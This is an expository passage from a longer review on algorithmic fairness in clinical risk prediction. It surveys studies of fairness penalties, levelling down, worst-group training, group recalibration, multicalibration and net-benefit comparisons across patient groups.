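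## Experiments that force predictions to match across groups

Matching predictions across groups should reduce accuracy when event rates differ, but theory alone does not determine how much accuracy a real clinical model would lose. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured this loss in the largest clinical study of the question, training neural networks on three American databases to predict yes-or-no outcomes.

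| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Sensitive attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum (insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | Intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days; death in intensive care; death in hospital | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

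They tried six fairness penalties at ten strengths for each of the 25 combinations, for a total of 1,500 settings. The Stanford records alone supplied 539,823 yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient had received a certain drug in a certain period. The features included sex, age group and, where the database recorded them, race and ethnicity, so group membership was a direct input to the networks.

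### How the penalty works

Training searches for the network parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)) + λR.

The first part is the average prediction error over N patients. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln f for a patient who had the event and −ln(1 − f) for one who did not. Confident wrong predictions therefore add a lot to it. R measures how much predictions differ between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah raised its weight λ from 0.001 to 10, multiplying it by the same factor at each step.

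The simplest penalty compares averages. If mₖ is the mean logarithm of the predictions in group k, and m is the mean for all patients, then

R = Σₖ (mₖ − m)².

This version encourages demographic parity. Computing the sum only over patients who had the event encourages equal opportunity, and adding the same sum over patients who did not have it encourages equalized odds. The other three penalties encourage the same three kinds of fairness but compare whole distributions, so they also capture differences in spread between groups with the same average.

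Suppose two groups of equal size have event rates of 10% and 20%, and the network predicts exactly those rates. The average loss is 0.413 and R is 0.24. Predicting 15% for everyone would raise the loss to 0.423 but reduce R to zero. At λ = 0.001, the penalty adds 0.00024 to the total, so training barely narrows the gap. At λ = 1, it adds 0.24, and training closes nearly all of the gap.

Very large values of λ can also push the network toward giving every patient the same prediction, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly but cannot rank patients by risk. About 5% of the Stanford patients were readmitted, and predicting 5% for all of them gives a loss of about 0.20, so even perfect predictions could reduce the loss by only that much. At λ = 10, an R of 0.02 adds the same amount to the total loss.

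### What the penalties did to clinical predictions

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah measured ranking by AUROC, which is the C-index for a yes-or-no outcome. Before they added any penalty, the Stanford readmission model gave these results:

| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUROC | Average overstatement of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 points |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 points |
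| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 points |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 points |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 points |

The model was least accurate at ranking Black patients by readmission risk. Its calibration errors were below one percentage point in every group, although the 0.74-point error for Black patients is about an eighth of their readmission rate. The test set held a tenth of the patients and included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. An AUROC based on so few events has a standard error of roughly 0.045, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.71 could be due to chance.

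Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity made the models worse for every group, with few exceptions, and performance fell steadily as the penalty weight λ increased. This is partly because equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among patients with the same outcome, which means every group must also have the same AUROC. When training cannot raise the lowest AUROC, it can reach equality only by lowering the others.

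Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. Some reduced performance as much as the other penalties did, and some changed it very little. In a few cases performance improved for one or more groups. The AUROC for readmission among Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at λ = 3.6, but this gain is also based on about 45 readmissions.

The penalties' effects on calibration also varied. Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity generally worsened calibration within each group as λ grew. Demographic parity penalties did little harm to the calibration of readmission predictions when the attribute was sex, but did about as much harm as the other penalties when it was age. Under some penalties, the same predicted risk also corresponded to different actual risks in different groups. Where these differences were large, they mainly affected a few groups, as when the researchers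 matched predictions of death in hospital across ages. Actual death rates ranged from 0.6% at ages 30 to 44 to 4.0% at ages 75 to 89.

Sometimes a penalty did not reduce the gap it targeted. When Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalised differences in equal opportunity between men and women in the Stanford readmission model, the gap rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest λ. The gap is the average distance predictions would have to move to match those for the whole population, summed over both sexes. It therefore started at only about 0.3 percentage points per sex, and the failure matters little in practice. One possible cause is a shortage of events, since only about 26 patients in each training batch of 512 would have been readmitted.

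Improving a model on one definition of fairness could also make it worse on another. Penalizing violations of equal opportunity in predictions of hospital death at Stanford moved the model further from demographic parity for all three attributes. When the model predicted readmission and the groups were defined by age, the same kind of penalty cut the demographic parity gap from 0.041 to 0.001, but it greatly reduced the AUROC in every age group. This pattern would appear if the predictions collapsed towards a single value.

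The study may overstate how much fairness worsens predictions. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah note that methods which treat fairness as a fixed constraint, instead of adding a penalty, might find better compromises. They also kept the network sizes and learning rates that had worked best without a penalty, and other settings might have suited the penalised networks better.

### Levelling down

The gap between groups can shrink even as patients are harmed. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls it "levelling down" when fairness is achieved by making the better-served group, or every group, worse off. Suppose a screening model finds 80% of cancers in group a and 60% in group b, and a developer considers three replacements.

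| | Cancers found in group a | Cancers found in group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Replacement 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Replacement 2 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Replacement 3 | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

All three replacements halve the gap. The first finds more cancers in group b, the second misses more in group a without helping anyone, and the third misses more in both. Readers of a paper that reports only the gap cannot distinguish them. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that the gap closed partly because the advantaged group did worse. The usual summary figure would not show this.

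To detect levelling down, a reader needs each group's results before and after the change, measured on patients who were not in the training data. The true positive rate is not enough by itself, because lowering the treatment threshold raises both it and the false positive rate, and the model may be no better at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Each group's AUROC and calibration error help show whether the model improved or only the threshold changed.

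Levelling down is a natural result of looking for the most accurate model among those that treat groups equally. Shifting a calibrated model's predictions raises its Brier score in proportion to the square of the shift, so moving two equally large groups' predictions halfway towards each other raises the score half as much as moving one group's all the way. But moving both lowers the higher-risk group's predictions, and some of its patients fall below the treatment threshold.

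Some of this harm is avoidable. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), which used non-medical data, found that existing methods often helped the disadvantaged group but significantly harmed the advantaged one. It proposes changing predictions only for the disadvantaged group and keeping the original model for everyone else. Across 32 tasks, this gave the disadvantaged group results similar to those of existing methods and reduced the other group's losses. A clinic could do this when prescribing statins, but not when allocating donated livers, which are scarce.

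Chest X-rays provide the clearest clinical example of levelling down. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods on two large image collections. Three add a weighted fairness term, and two of those use penalties from the 2020 study. Raising the weight did not improve AUROC or calibration for any group, and whenever these methods found more true cases, they also raised more false alarms. At high weights, error rates became equal across groups, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened. The finding agrees with the results from health records, but it is not an independent replication because Pfohl worked on both studies.

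### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can avoid rewarding levelling down by aiming for the best possible result in the worst-served group:

minimise over θ the largest value, over groups g, of the average loss in group g.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a common way to do this. During training, it repeatedly increases the weight of groups with high loss, so their errors count more in the next step.

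Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on health records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021; journal version in *Scientific Reports*, 2022). They predicted the same three outcomes at Stanford, now with 212,140 patients, and deaths in two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They compared ordinary training on all patients with five versions of DRO and three simpler alternatives: a separate model for each group, samples with equal numbers from each group, and settings chosen for the best result in the worst-off group.

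Cross-entropy loss, like the Brier score, tends to be higher where events are more common, so the group with the highest loss may not be the worst off. At Stanford, the groups' order by loss largely followed their death rates and had little to do with their AUROC or calibration. One version of DRO therefore adjusted for event rates, and another used the AUROC to identify the worst-off group.

The alternatives rarely improved on ordinary training. None of them improved the readmission model or the two intensive-care models. For long hospital stays, some improved overall calibration but not the loss. Most of the clear improvements were in predictions of death at Stanford, where ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.827 and an average calibration error of 0.27 percentage points.

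| Alternative | Improvement over ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | Calibration error for Black patients fell by 0.35 points, from 0.65 |
| Separate model for each age group | Calibration error fell by 0.30 points at ages 18 to 29 and by 0.27 points at ages 30 to 44 |
| Settings chosen by the worst group's AUROC | Overall AUROC rose by 0.007; it rose by 0.013 for patients of "Other" race and by 0.007 for women |
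| DRO | Calibration error at ages 75 to 89 fell by 0.37 points, from 0.68 |

Some of these gains are large relative to the original error. The calibration error for Black patients, for example, was halved. But choosing settings by AUROC also made overall calibration worse, and a few of the gains may be due to chance. The study compared each alternative on three measures in 13 groups, and with 95% confidence intervals, about one comparison in 40 will show a gain even when the alternative is no better.

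In the X-ray study, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that no method designed for the worst-off group did better than simply balancing the number of patients from each group.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who want better predictions for a particular group may need more patients from that group or more informative predictors. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested adding patients, using records from 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units. They trained each model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and checked the accuracy for each racial group at the first hospital.

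Adding more data did not reliably help. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, extra data improved overall accuracy but sometimes made predictions much worse for Black patients, even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Choosing data with more patients from the target group did not predict success, nor did choosing patients who resembled that group at the first hospital. Each test used only 400 patients, so the results for small groups are noisy. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining extra data with recalibration.

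### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

A model may also become less fair when it moves to another hospital, because hospitals differ. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared errors that could delay treatment, such as missing a disease or labelling an ill patient's X-ray as healthy.

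With ordinary training at the Boston hospital, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several fairness methods closed this gap with little change in AUROC, either overall or in the worst-off group. One of them, DANN, trains the network so that its internal features reveal as little as possible about a patient's group.

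This result is more encouraging than the one from the 2022 X-ray study, but the test was also easier, because equalising error rates at a single threshold is less demanding than matching whole distributions of predictions. However, in models that recognise healthy X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 when patients were grouped by age. Fairer models also scored worse on other measures of accuracy.

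Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and sensitive attribute. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs across groups defined by sex and race.

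A network that is fair at one hospital can be less fair at another. One network was trained on images from Stanford. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. The Boston hospital could not have predicted this difference from either group's results at Stanford.

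Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model without seeing data from the new hospital. Averaged over 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and attribute, choosing models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps than choosing models with the smallest gap at the original hospital. All of these models identify a condition already present in an image, so the results are only indirect evidence about scores that predict future events from health records.

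### Newer results and simpler models

Experiments from 2026 confirm that no fairness method works reliably, but they also include cases where a large gain in fairness cost little accuracy. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested 12 methods on seven types of model. They predicted stroke within two years in 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and compared four groups defined by race and sex. Five of the seven model types gave these results before any correction, where a gap of 0 means equal error rates and 1 is the largest possible:

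| Model | AUROC | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 0.329 |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.063 |
| LightGBM (a large set of trees) | 0.826 | 0.360 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.269 |

The interpretable models had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in fairness. Logistic regression had a slightly smaller fairness gap than LightGBM but a much larger one than the random forest, which was also more accurate. These estimates are imprecise because the test set had only about 350 strokes across the four groups.

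Most attempts to narrow the equalized odds gap failed. Using a single method narrowed it in only 22.3% of runs, and on average the gap grew by 0.072 and the AUROC fell by 0.011. Combining methods narrowed the gap in 26.2% of runs, but on average it grew by 0.163 and the AUROC fell by 0.048.

The best combinations did much better. Reweighting the patients and averaging five random forests trained on group-balanced samples reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and lowered the AUROC only from 0.824 to 0.813. A similar combination made the decision tree both fairer and more accurate, but its five averaged trees are harder to read than one. Souligne and colleagues highlighted these combinations because they performed well, so the combinations may do less well on new patients. In simulated data with a known source of bias, single methods narrowed the gap on average and lowered the AUROC by only 0.0014.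 A developer who knows why a gap exists is therefore more likely to choose a method that works.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) reports steadier gains in models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. Three correction methods narrowed differences in false positive rates between ethnic groups, including in logistic regression, but fairness still traded off against error rates.

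Most of the evidence in this section comes from neural networks, so its estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce performance may not hold for interpretable models. The 2020 study used only neural networks. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues fitted logistic regression only when they trained a separate model for each group, and they warn that simpler models or smaller datasets may show benefits that large networks and datasets do not. A Cox model that fits a small group badly could gain more from reweighting than a network that already fits it well, but it also has less flexibility to satisfy a fairness penalty.

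None of these studies used survival models either. They predicted yes-or-no outcomes, often within a hospital stay or 30 days, when few patients are lost to follow-up. Souligne and colleagues followed patients for longer, but they counted someone as stroke-free only if the records continued beyond two years, which excludes stroke-free patients with shorter follow-up. Such a rule would exclude far more patients from a ten-year model.

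## Experiments that correct calibration or decision thresholds by group

Developers can correct a model's predictions separately for each group after the model is built, whereas a fairness penalty changes the model itself. They need only each group's predictions and later outcomes, so the same correction works for a Cox model and a neural network.

The Pooled Cohort Equations, the American heart-risk formulas that preceded PREVENT, are four Cox models, one each for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* compares their predictions with outcomes among Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California. The formulas overstated ten-year risk in all four groups, by 68% in White women and 125% in Black men. A Black man with a predicted risk of 10% therefore had a real risk of about 4.4%.

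### Recalibrating each group separately

The usual correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk.

Each group gets its own a and b. With a = −0.87 and b = 1, a prediction of 10% becomes 4.4%. A b below 1 makes the predictions less spread out. As long as b is positive, patients keep their order within the group, so the group's C-index stays the same. In the Californian data, recalibration brought average predictions closer to observed risks in every group except White women, and the C-indices did not change. In a Cox model, multiplying the group's hazard by a constant is equivalent to changing a, and it adds only one number to the published table.

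Changing a alone is often not enough. A hospital system in New York uses a model to flag patients at risk of malnutrition. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that fitting both a and b improved this model's calibration overall and across patient subgroups, and generally worked better than fitting a alone.

Applying the same correction to all patients can widen the differences between groups by some measures. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, used records of 1.3 million patients in Ontario to predict who would be kept in hospital longer than medically necessary. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. They trained both models on samples in which delays were much more common than in reality,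 so the raw predictions were far too high. Applying one correction to everyone reduced XGBoost's Brier score from 0.175 to 0.069. But the ratio between groups' calibration errors moved further from 1, especially between the sexes and between neighbourhoods with more and less stable housing.

The ratio between two groups' errors can get worse even when errors fall in both groups, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. For example, if the average errors fall from 32 and 28 percentage points to 14 and 11, the ratio rises from 1.14 to 1.27, but the difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.

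Correcting the models separately for each group helped only partly. When Ghazalbash and colleagues recalibrated by housing stability, the ratio for sex came close to equality, at 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and housing stability stayed between 1.21 and 1.36. Recalibrating by sex nearly equalized the errors of men and women but did less for people in unstable housing. The models' ability to rank patients within each group hardly changed.

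A correction may also go out of date. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that medical models often perform worse when patients change over time or between places. In Ontario, the researchers also trained their models on patients first admitted before 2014 and tested them on patients first admitted from 2015 onwards. The recalibrated XGBoost model remained accurate on average, but the recalibrated logistic regression understated risk: patients with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 24%. Both models were tested on the same patients, so a change in how common delays were cannot by itself explain why only one of them failed.

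### Correcting many overlapping groups

Recalibrating by sex can miss an error that affects only poor women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which handles many overlapping groups at once. The developer lists the groups and sets a limit on the difference between a group's average prediction and its event rate. The algorithm finds a group that exceeds the limit, shifts its predictions by the difference, and repeats until no group exceeds the limit. The full method makes these comparisons within bands of predicted risk, such as 0% to 10%, so that errors at low and high risks cannot cancel out.

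Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 12%, and the four groups in this table are equally large. For simplicity, the example ignores the bands.

| | Observed risk | Original prediction | Women +3, men −3 | Deprived areas +3 | Other areas −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in deprived areas | 18% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Women in other areas | 12% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Men in deprived areas | 12% | 12% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
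| Men in other areas | 6% | 12% | 9% | 9% | 6% |

The original model is correct on average but understates women's risk, which is 15%. The algorithm therefore adds 3 percentage points to all women's predictions and subtracts 3 from all men's. People in deprived areas now have an average prediction of 12% but an observed risk of 15%, so the algorithm raises their predictions by 3 points. This temporarily raises women's average prediction to 16.5%, which is too high, until the last step lowers predictions in other areas.

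Each shift also makes the model more accurate on the patients used for the correction. By the earlier formula p·d², the first shift for women lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045. Since the score can't fall below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop. But the gain may not carry over to new patients, because a difference in a small group may be due to chance, so developers set a minimum group size. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version that corrects differences of more than one percentage point in groups that contain at least 0.1% of patients.

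A limit of one percentage point on calibration error allows an error of half the true risk in a group with a 2% risk, but only one-fortieth of it in a group with a 40% risk. Proportional multicalibration instead limits the error as a share of the group's observed risk.

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest clinical test, which used records from Clalit, an Israeli health plan. The researchers applied an adapted version of the algorithm to the Pooled Cohort Equations in 1,021,041 patients and to FRAX, a fracture risk score, in 1,116,324. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Before the adjustment, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups.

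In the team's first results, presented in 2019, the ratio comparing predicted with observed heart risk was above 1.49 in a fifth of the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth. After the correction, these limits narrowed to 1.07 and 0.97. The AUROC did not fall for either score. In the 2021 results, the variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for heart risk and 94.3% for fractures, so its standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%.

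These results are more convincing because they come from patients whose data the algorithm had not used. But as *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes, Barda and colleagues tested the correction only within the same health plan and only in groups of at least 5,000 patients. Few hospitals have enough patients to correct hundreds of groups this way.

The algorithm can also work from published figures. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how, early in the pandemic, the model's developers used the algorithm to match their predictions to reported death rates for each age group and sex. They had planned to do the same for patients with other illnesses, but decided the published data on those illnesses were not good enough.

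### Deciding which groups need correction

All these methods require a developer to choose the groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that searches for them. To check age, for example, the algorithm computes the share of observed deaths and the share of predicted deaths among patients below each possible age. If patients under 70 account for 50% of observed deaths but 40% of predicted ones, the model may be understating their risk relative to that of older patients. The algorithm shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. If the real gap is too large to attribute to chance, it splits the patients at that age and repeats the search within each part.

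Neher and Wolfson applied this to six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from a large clinical trial. Model performance consistently differed by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. A developer who compared only men and women would have missed some of these differences.

A model can be correct and still predict more events than are observed, because treatment may have prevented some of them. Suppose a group's risk without treatment is 8%, and half its members take a statin that cuts their risk by 27.5%. The observed risk is then 6.9%. Recalibrating the model to 6.9% would put the group below a treatment threshold of 7.5% and withdraw the statins that had lowered its risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without treatment and compare the predictions with that. Their estimate depends on records of why some patients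 received treatment and others did not.

### What calibration is worth in treatment decisions

Net benefit measures the value of a model's treatment decisions. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

At a 10% threshold, net benefit subtracts a ninth of a true positive for each false positive. In the earlier example with risks of 35% and 5%, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 46 in group A and 139 in group B. Raising group A's true positive rate to group B's would reduce group A's net benefit to 14, while lowering group B's rate to group A's would reduce group B's net benefit to 93.

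If a model is calibrated in every group, and the benefits and harms of treatment are the same across groups, the same threshold gives every group its highest net benefit. If the model overstates risk, so that patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 7.5%, doctors who want to treat at a true risk of 7.5% should use a threshold of 10%. This leads to the same treatment decisions as recalibrating the predictions.

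In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether fairness methods could do better than this. They predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke in 5.8 million insured Americans aged 40 to 75 who had not taken statins. The estimated risk ranged from 8.3% in Asian patients to 13.6% in Black patients. They assumed that a statin lowers anyone's risk by 27.5%. A patient at a treatment threshold of 7.5% therefore gains 2.1 percentage points, and the harm of treatment is assumed to equal that gain. A patient with a 15% risk gains 4.1 points, or 2.0 after subtracting the harm.

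Unlike the studies of short-term outcomes, this one had heavy censoring. Within ten years, about 82% of patients died of other causes, left their insurer or started a statin before any event was recorded. Each patient with a known outcome therefore had to represent five or six patients on average, or about 16 if their race was recorded as "Other". The results depend on the assumption that the recorded data account for why follow-up ended early.

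No fairness method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients followed by an adjustment for miscalibration. The methods included separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and training to improve performance for the worst-off group. Before the adjustment, some did better than ordinary training, but only because they happened to be better calibrated near the decision threshold.

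Pfohl and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for violating equalized odds. A weak penalty slightly improved calibration, because the original model overstated risk. With a strong penalty, predictions clustered around the average risk and net benefit fell in every group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration, which would lead doctors to treat at the wrong level of risk, and less came from poorer ranking. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without the penalty.

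Some of the same researchers found a similar conflict in a much simpler model, a logistic regression with the usual heart-risk predictors. They compared group recalibration with an equalized odds penalty, using data on 25,619 people from six American studies. American guidelines at the time advised doctors to consider a statin above a ten-year risk of 7.5% and a high dose above 20%.

| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds penalty |
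|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk when the model predicts 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Observed risk when the model predicts 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

With the penalty, a patient whose real risk was 40% would typically fall below the threshold for a high dose. The estimate of 43.6% is uncertain (95% interval about 33% to 54%), but even the lower end is far above 20%. The AUROC fell only from 0.827 to 0.822, so it hardly reflected the problem.

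Recalibration also had harmful effects. At the 7.5% threshold, it increased the standard deviation of the groups' false negative rates from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. Among Black men with a predicted risk of 20%, the observed risk was 16.7% before recalibration and 27.1% after it, so the model went from overstating their risk to understating it. The researchers had only 2,562 people to fit the corrections for four groups, and few of those people were at high risk. With so little data, a developer may do better not to recalibrate a model that is already acceptable.

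Pfohl and colleagues recommend that developers aim for a calibrated model that predicts well in every group, rather than for equal error rates. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 74 papers that measured fairness, robustness or similar properties, and found that only Pfohl and colleagues gave a concrete recommendation on how to use such a measure to improve a system.

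### Comparing benefit between groups

Ordinary net benefit is useful for choosing between models within a group, but it can mislead when comparing groups. If doctors treat nobody, it is zero in every group, even though the policy hurts a group with more disease much more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the group's starting position:

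subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit,

where π is the share of the group that would have the event without treatment, and λ is the share of events that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means that the disease places no burden on the group.

In the example with groups A and B, with λ = 0.275, the model raises subgroup net benefit from 0.900 to 0.913 in group A and from 0.800 to 0.838 in group B, which narrows the gap between them. Ordinary net benefit is three times as high in group B, which makes the model appear to favour that group, but group B also has twice as many events.

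Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue that a model should be judged by whether it raises this figure in the worst-off group. If there is no limit on how many people can be treated, this does not conflict with helping the whole population, because the overall figure is the average of the groups' figures, weighted by group size. Developers can use whichever model works best for each group.

They tested the measure with a logistic regression that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years in 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a volunteer study. People with a predicted risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise programme, which they assumed prevents 58% of cases. The figures are per 10,000 people.

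| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

Every group gained, and the gap between the White and Asian groups narrowed from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would have reduced the Asian group's 55-point gain by 32 points, because the model then underestimated its risk. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme would also have narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. Comparing net benefit by subgroup therefore makes such levelling down visible. XGBoost performed about as well as logistic regression, so its extra complexity brought no clear advantage.

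The measure depends on the choice of threshold and on how well the treatment works. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used a single estimate of the treatment's effect, 58%, for all ethnic groups, although their formula allows different values for different groups. Only 1.6% of the participants were Black and 2.1% Asian, so the results for these groups are also less precise.

Decision thresholds complicate comparisons between groups in another way. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tested a logistic regression developed at Stanford to predict which surgical patients would still be getting opioids months later. The test used data from 397,150 patients in the American health system for military veterans, where this outcome was more than twice as common as at Stanford. The AUROC fell from 0.74 at Stanford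 to 0.70. It was 0.68 among veterans who had not taken opioids before surgery and 0.63 among those who had.

Retraining on veterans' records raised the overall AUROC to 0.82 and improved predictions in most groups, but a gap remained between patients with and without earlier opioid use. Among patients with earlier use, the model was useful only at higher thresholds. Treating everyone stopped being worthwhile at a threshold of about 50% in the veterans' data, up from about 20% in the Stanford data.

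Naderalvojoud and colleagues see this shift as a reason to monitor high-risk groups separately, but it is weaker evidence of unfairness than the AUROC gap. The net benefit of treating everyone reaches zero when the threshold equals the group's event rate, so in a group where half the patients have the outcome, that threshold would be 50% for any model. The separate model they suggest for earlier opioid users might narrow the AUROC gap, but it would not change that threshold.

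Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost did not solve the problem either. Before retraining, the two models had similar gaps by race, diabetes and earlier opioid use. XGBoost had larger gaps by sex and obesity, and smaller gaps by depression and ethnicity.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A hospital could also use different thresholds for different groups. The main objection is that two patients with the same risk may then be treated differently because of their race or sex. Choosing thresholds to equalize error rates has this effect when the model is already calibrated, and it also lowers net benefit.

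The objection does not apply when different thresholds correct a miscalibrated score, because a single threshold already treats people at the same real risk differently. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening in which the model does not use race or ethnicity. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit them, while about 9% of White patients would have one expected to do them more harm than good. Lowering the threshold for Asian patients and raising it for White patients would bring both thresholds closer to the same real risk. Thresholds can also differ for medical reasons, if a treatment works better or causes more harm in one group.

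The harder cases arise when treatment is too scarce for everyone who would benefit. Pfohl and colleagues note that even a calibrated model with a single threshold may then leave some groups with more unmet need than others. They want patients and other stakeholders to help decide how to allocate the treatment.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted the risk of lung cancer within six years in 480,488 people, and tried different screening thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the choice of thresholds changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but the overall benefit by only 0.8. If the fifths are the same size, the policy that most favours deprived people would reduce the benefit to everyone else by about 2 per 10,000. With enough scans for 5% of people, everyone above the recommended risk threshold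 of 1.5% could have one, so the hospital would not have to choose which group to favour.

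## Clinical tools revised to treat groups more fairly

Developers have also revised tools that hospitals already use, sometimes mainly to treat groups more fairly. Researchers can then compare patients from before and after the revision. Unlike experiments on stored records, these comparisons cover real decisions, but they are observational. A revision usually changes several parts of a tool at once, and medicine also changes over time, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

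### Predicting illness instead of cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctors. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

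The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year. Its predictions were close to calibrated across Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

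A count of recorded conditions can miss disease in people who seldom see a doctor, but this would tend to make the gap look smaller. Laboratory results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

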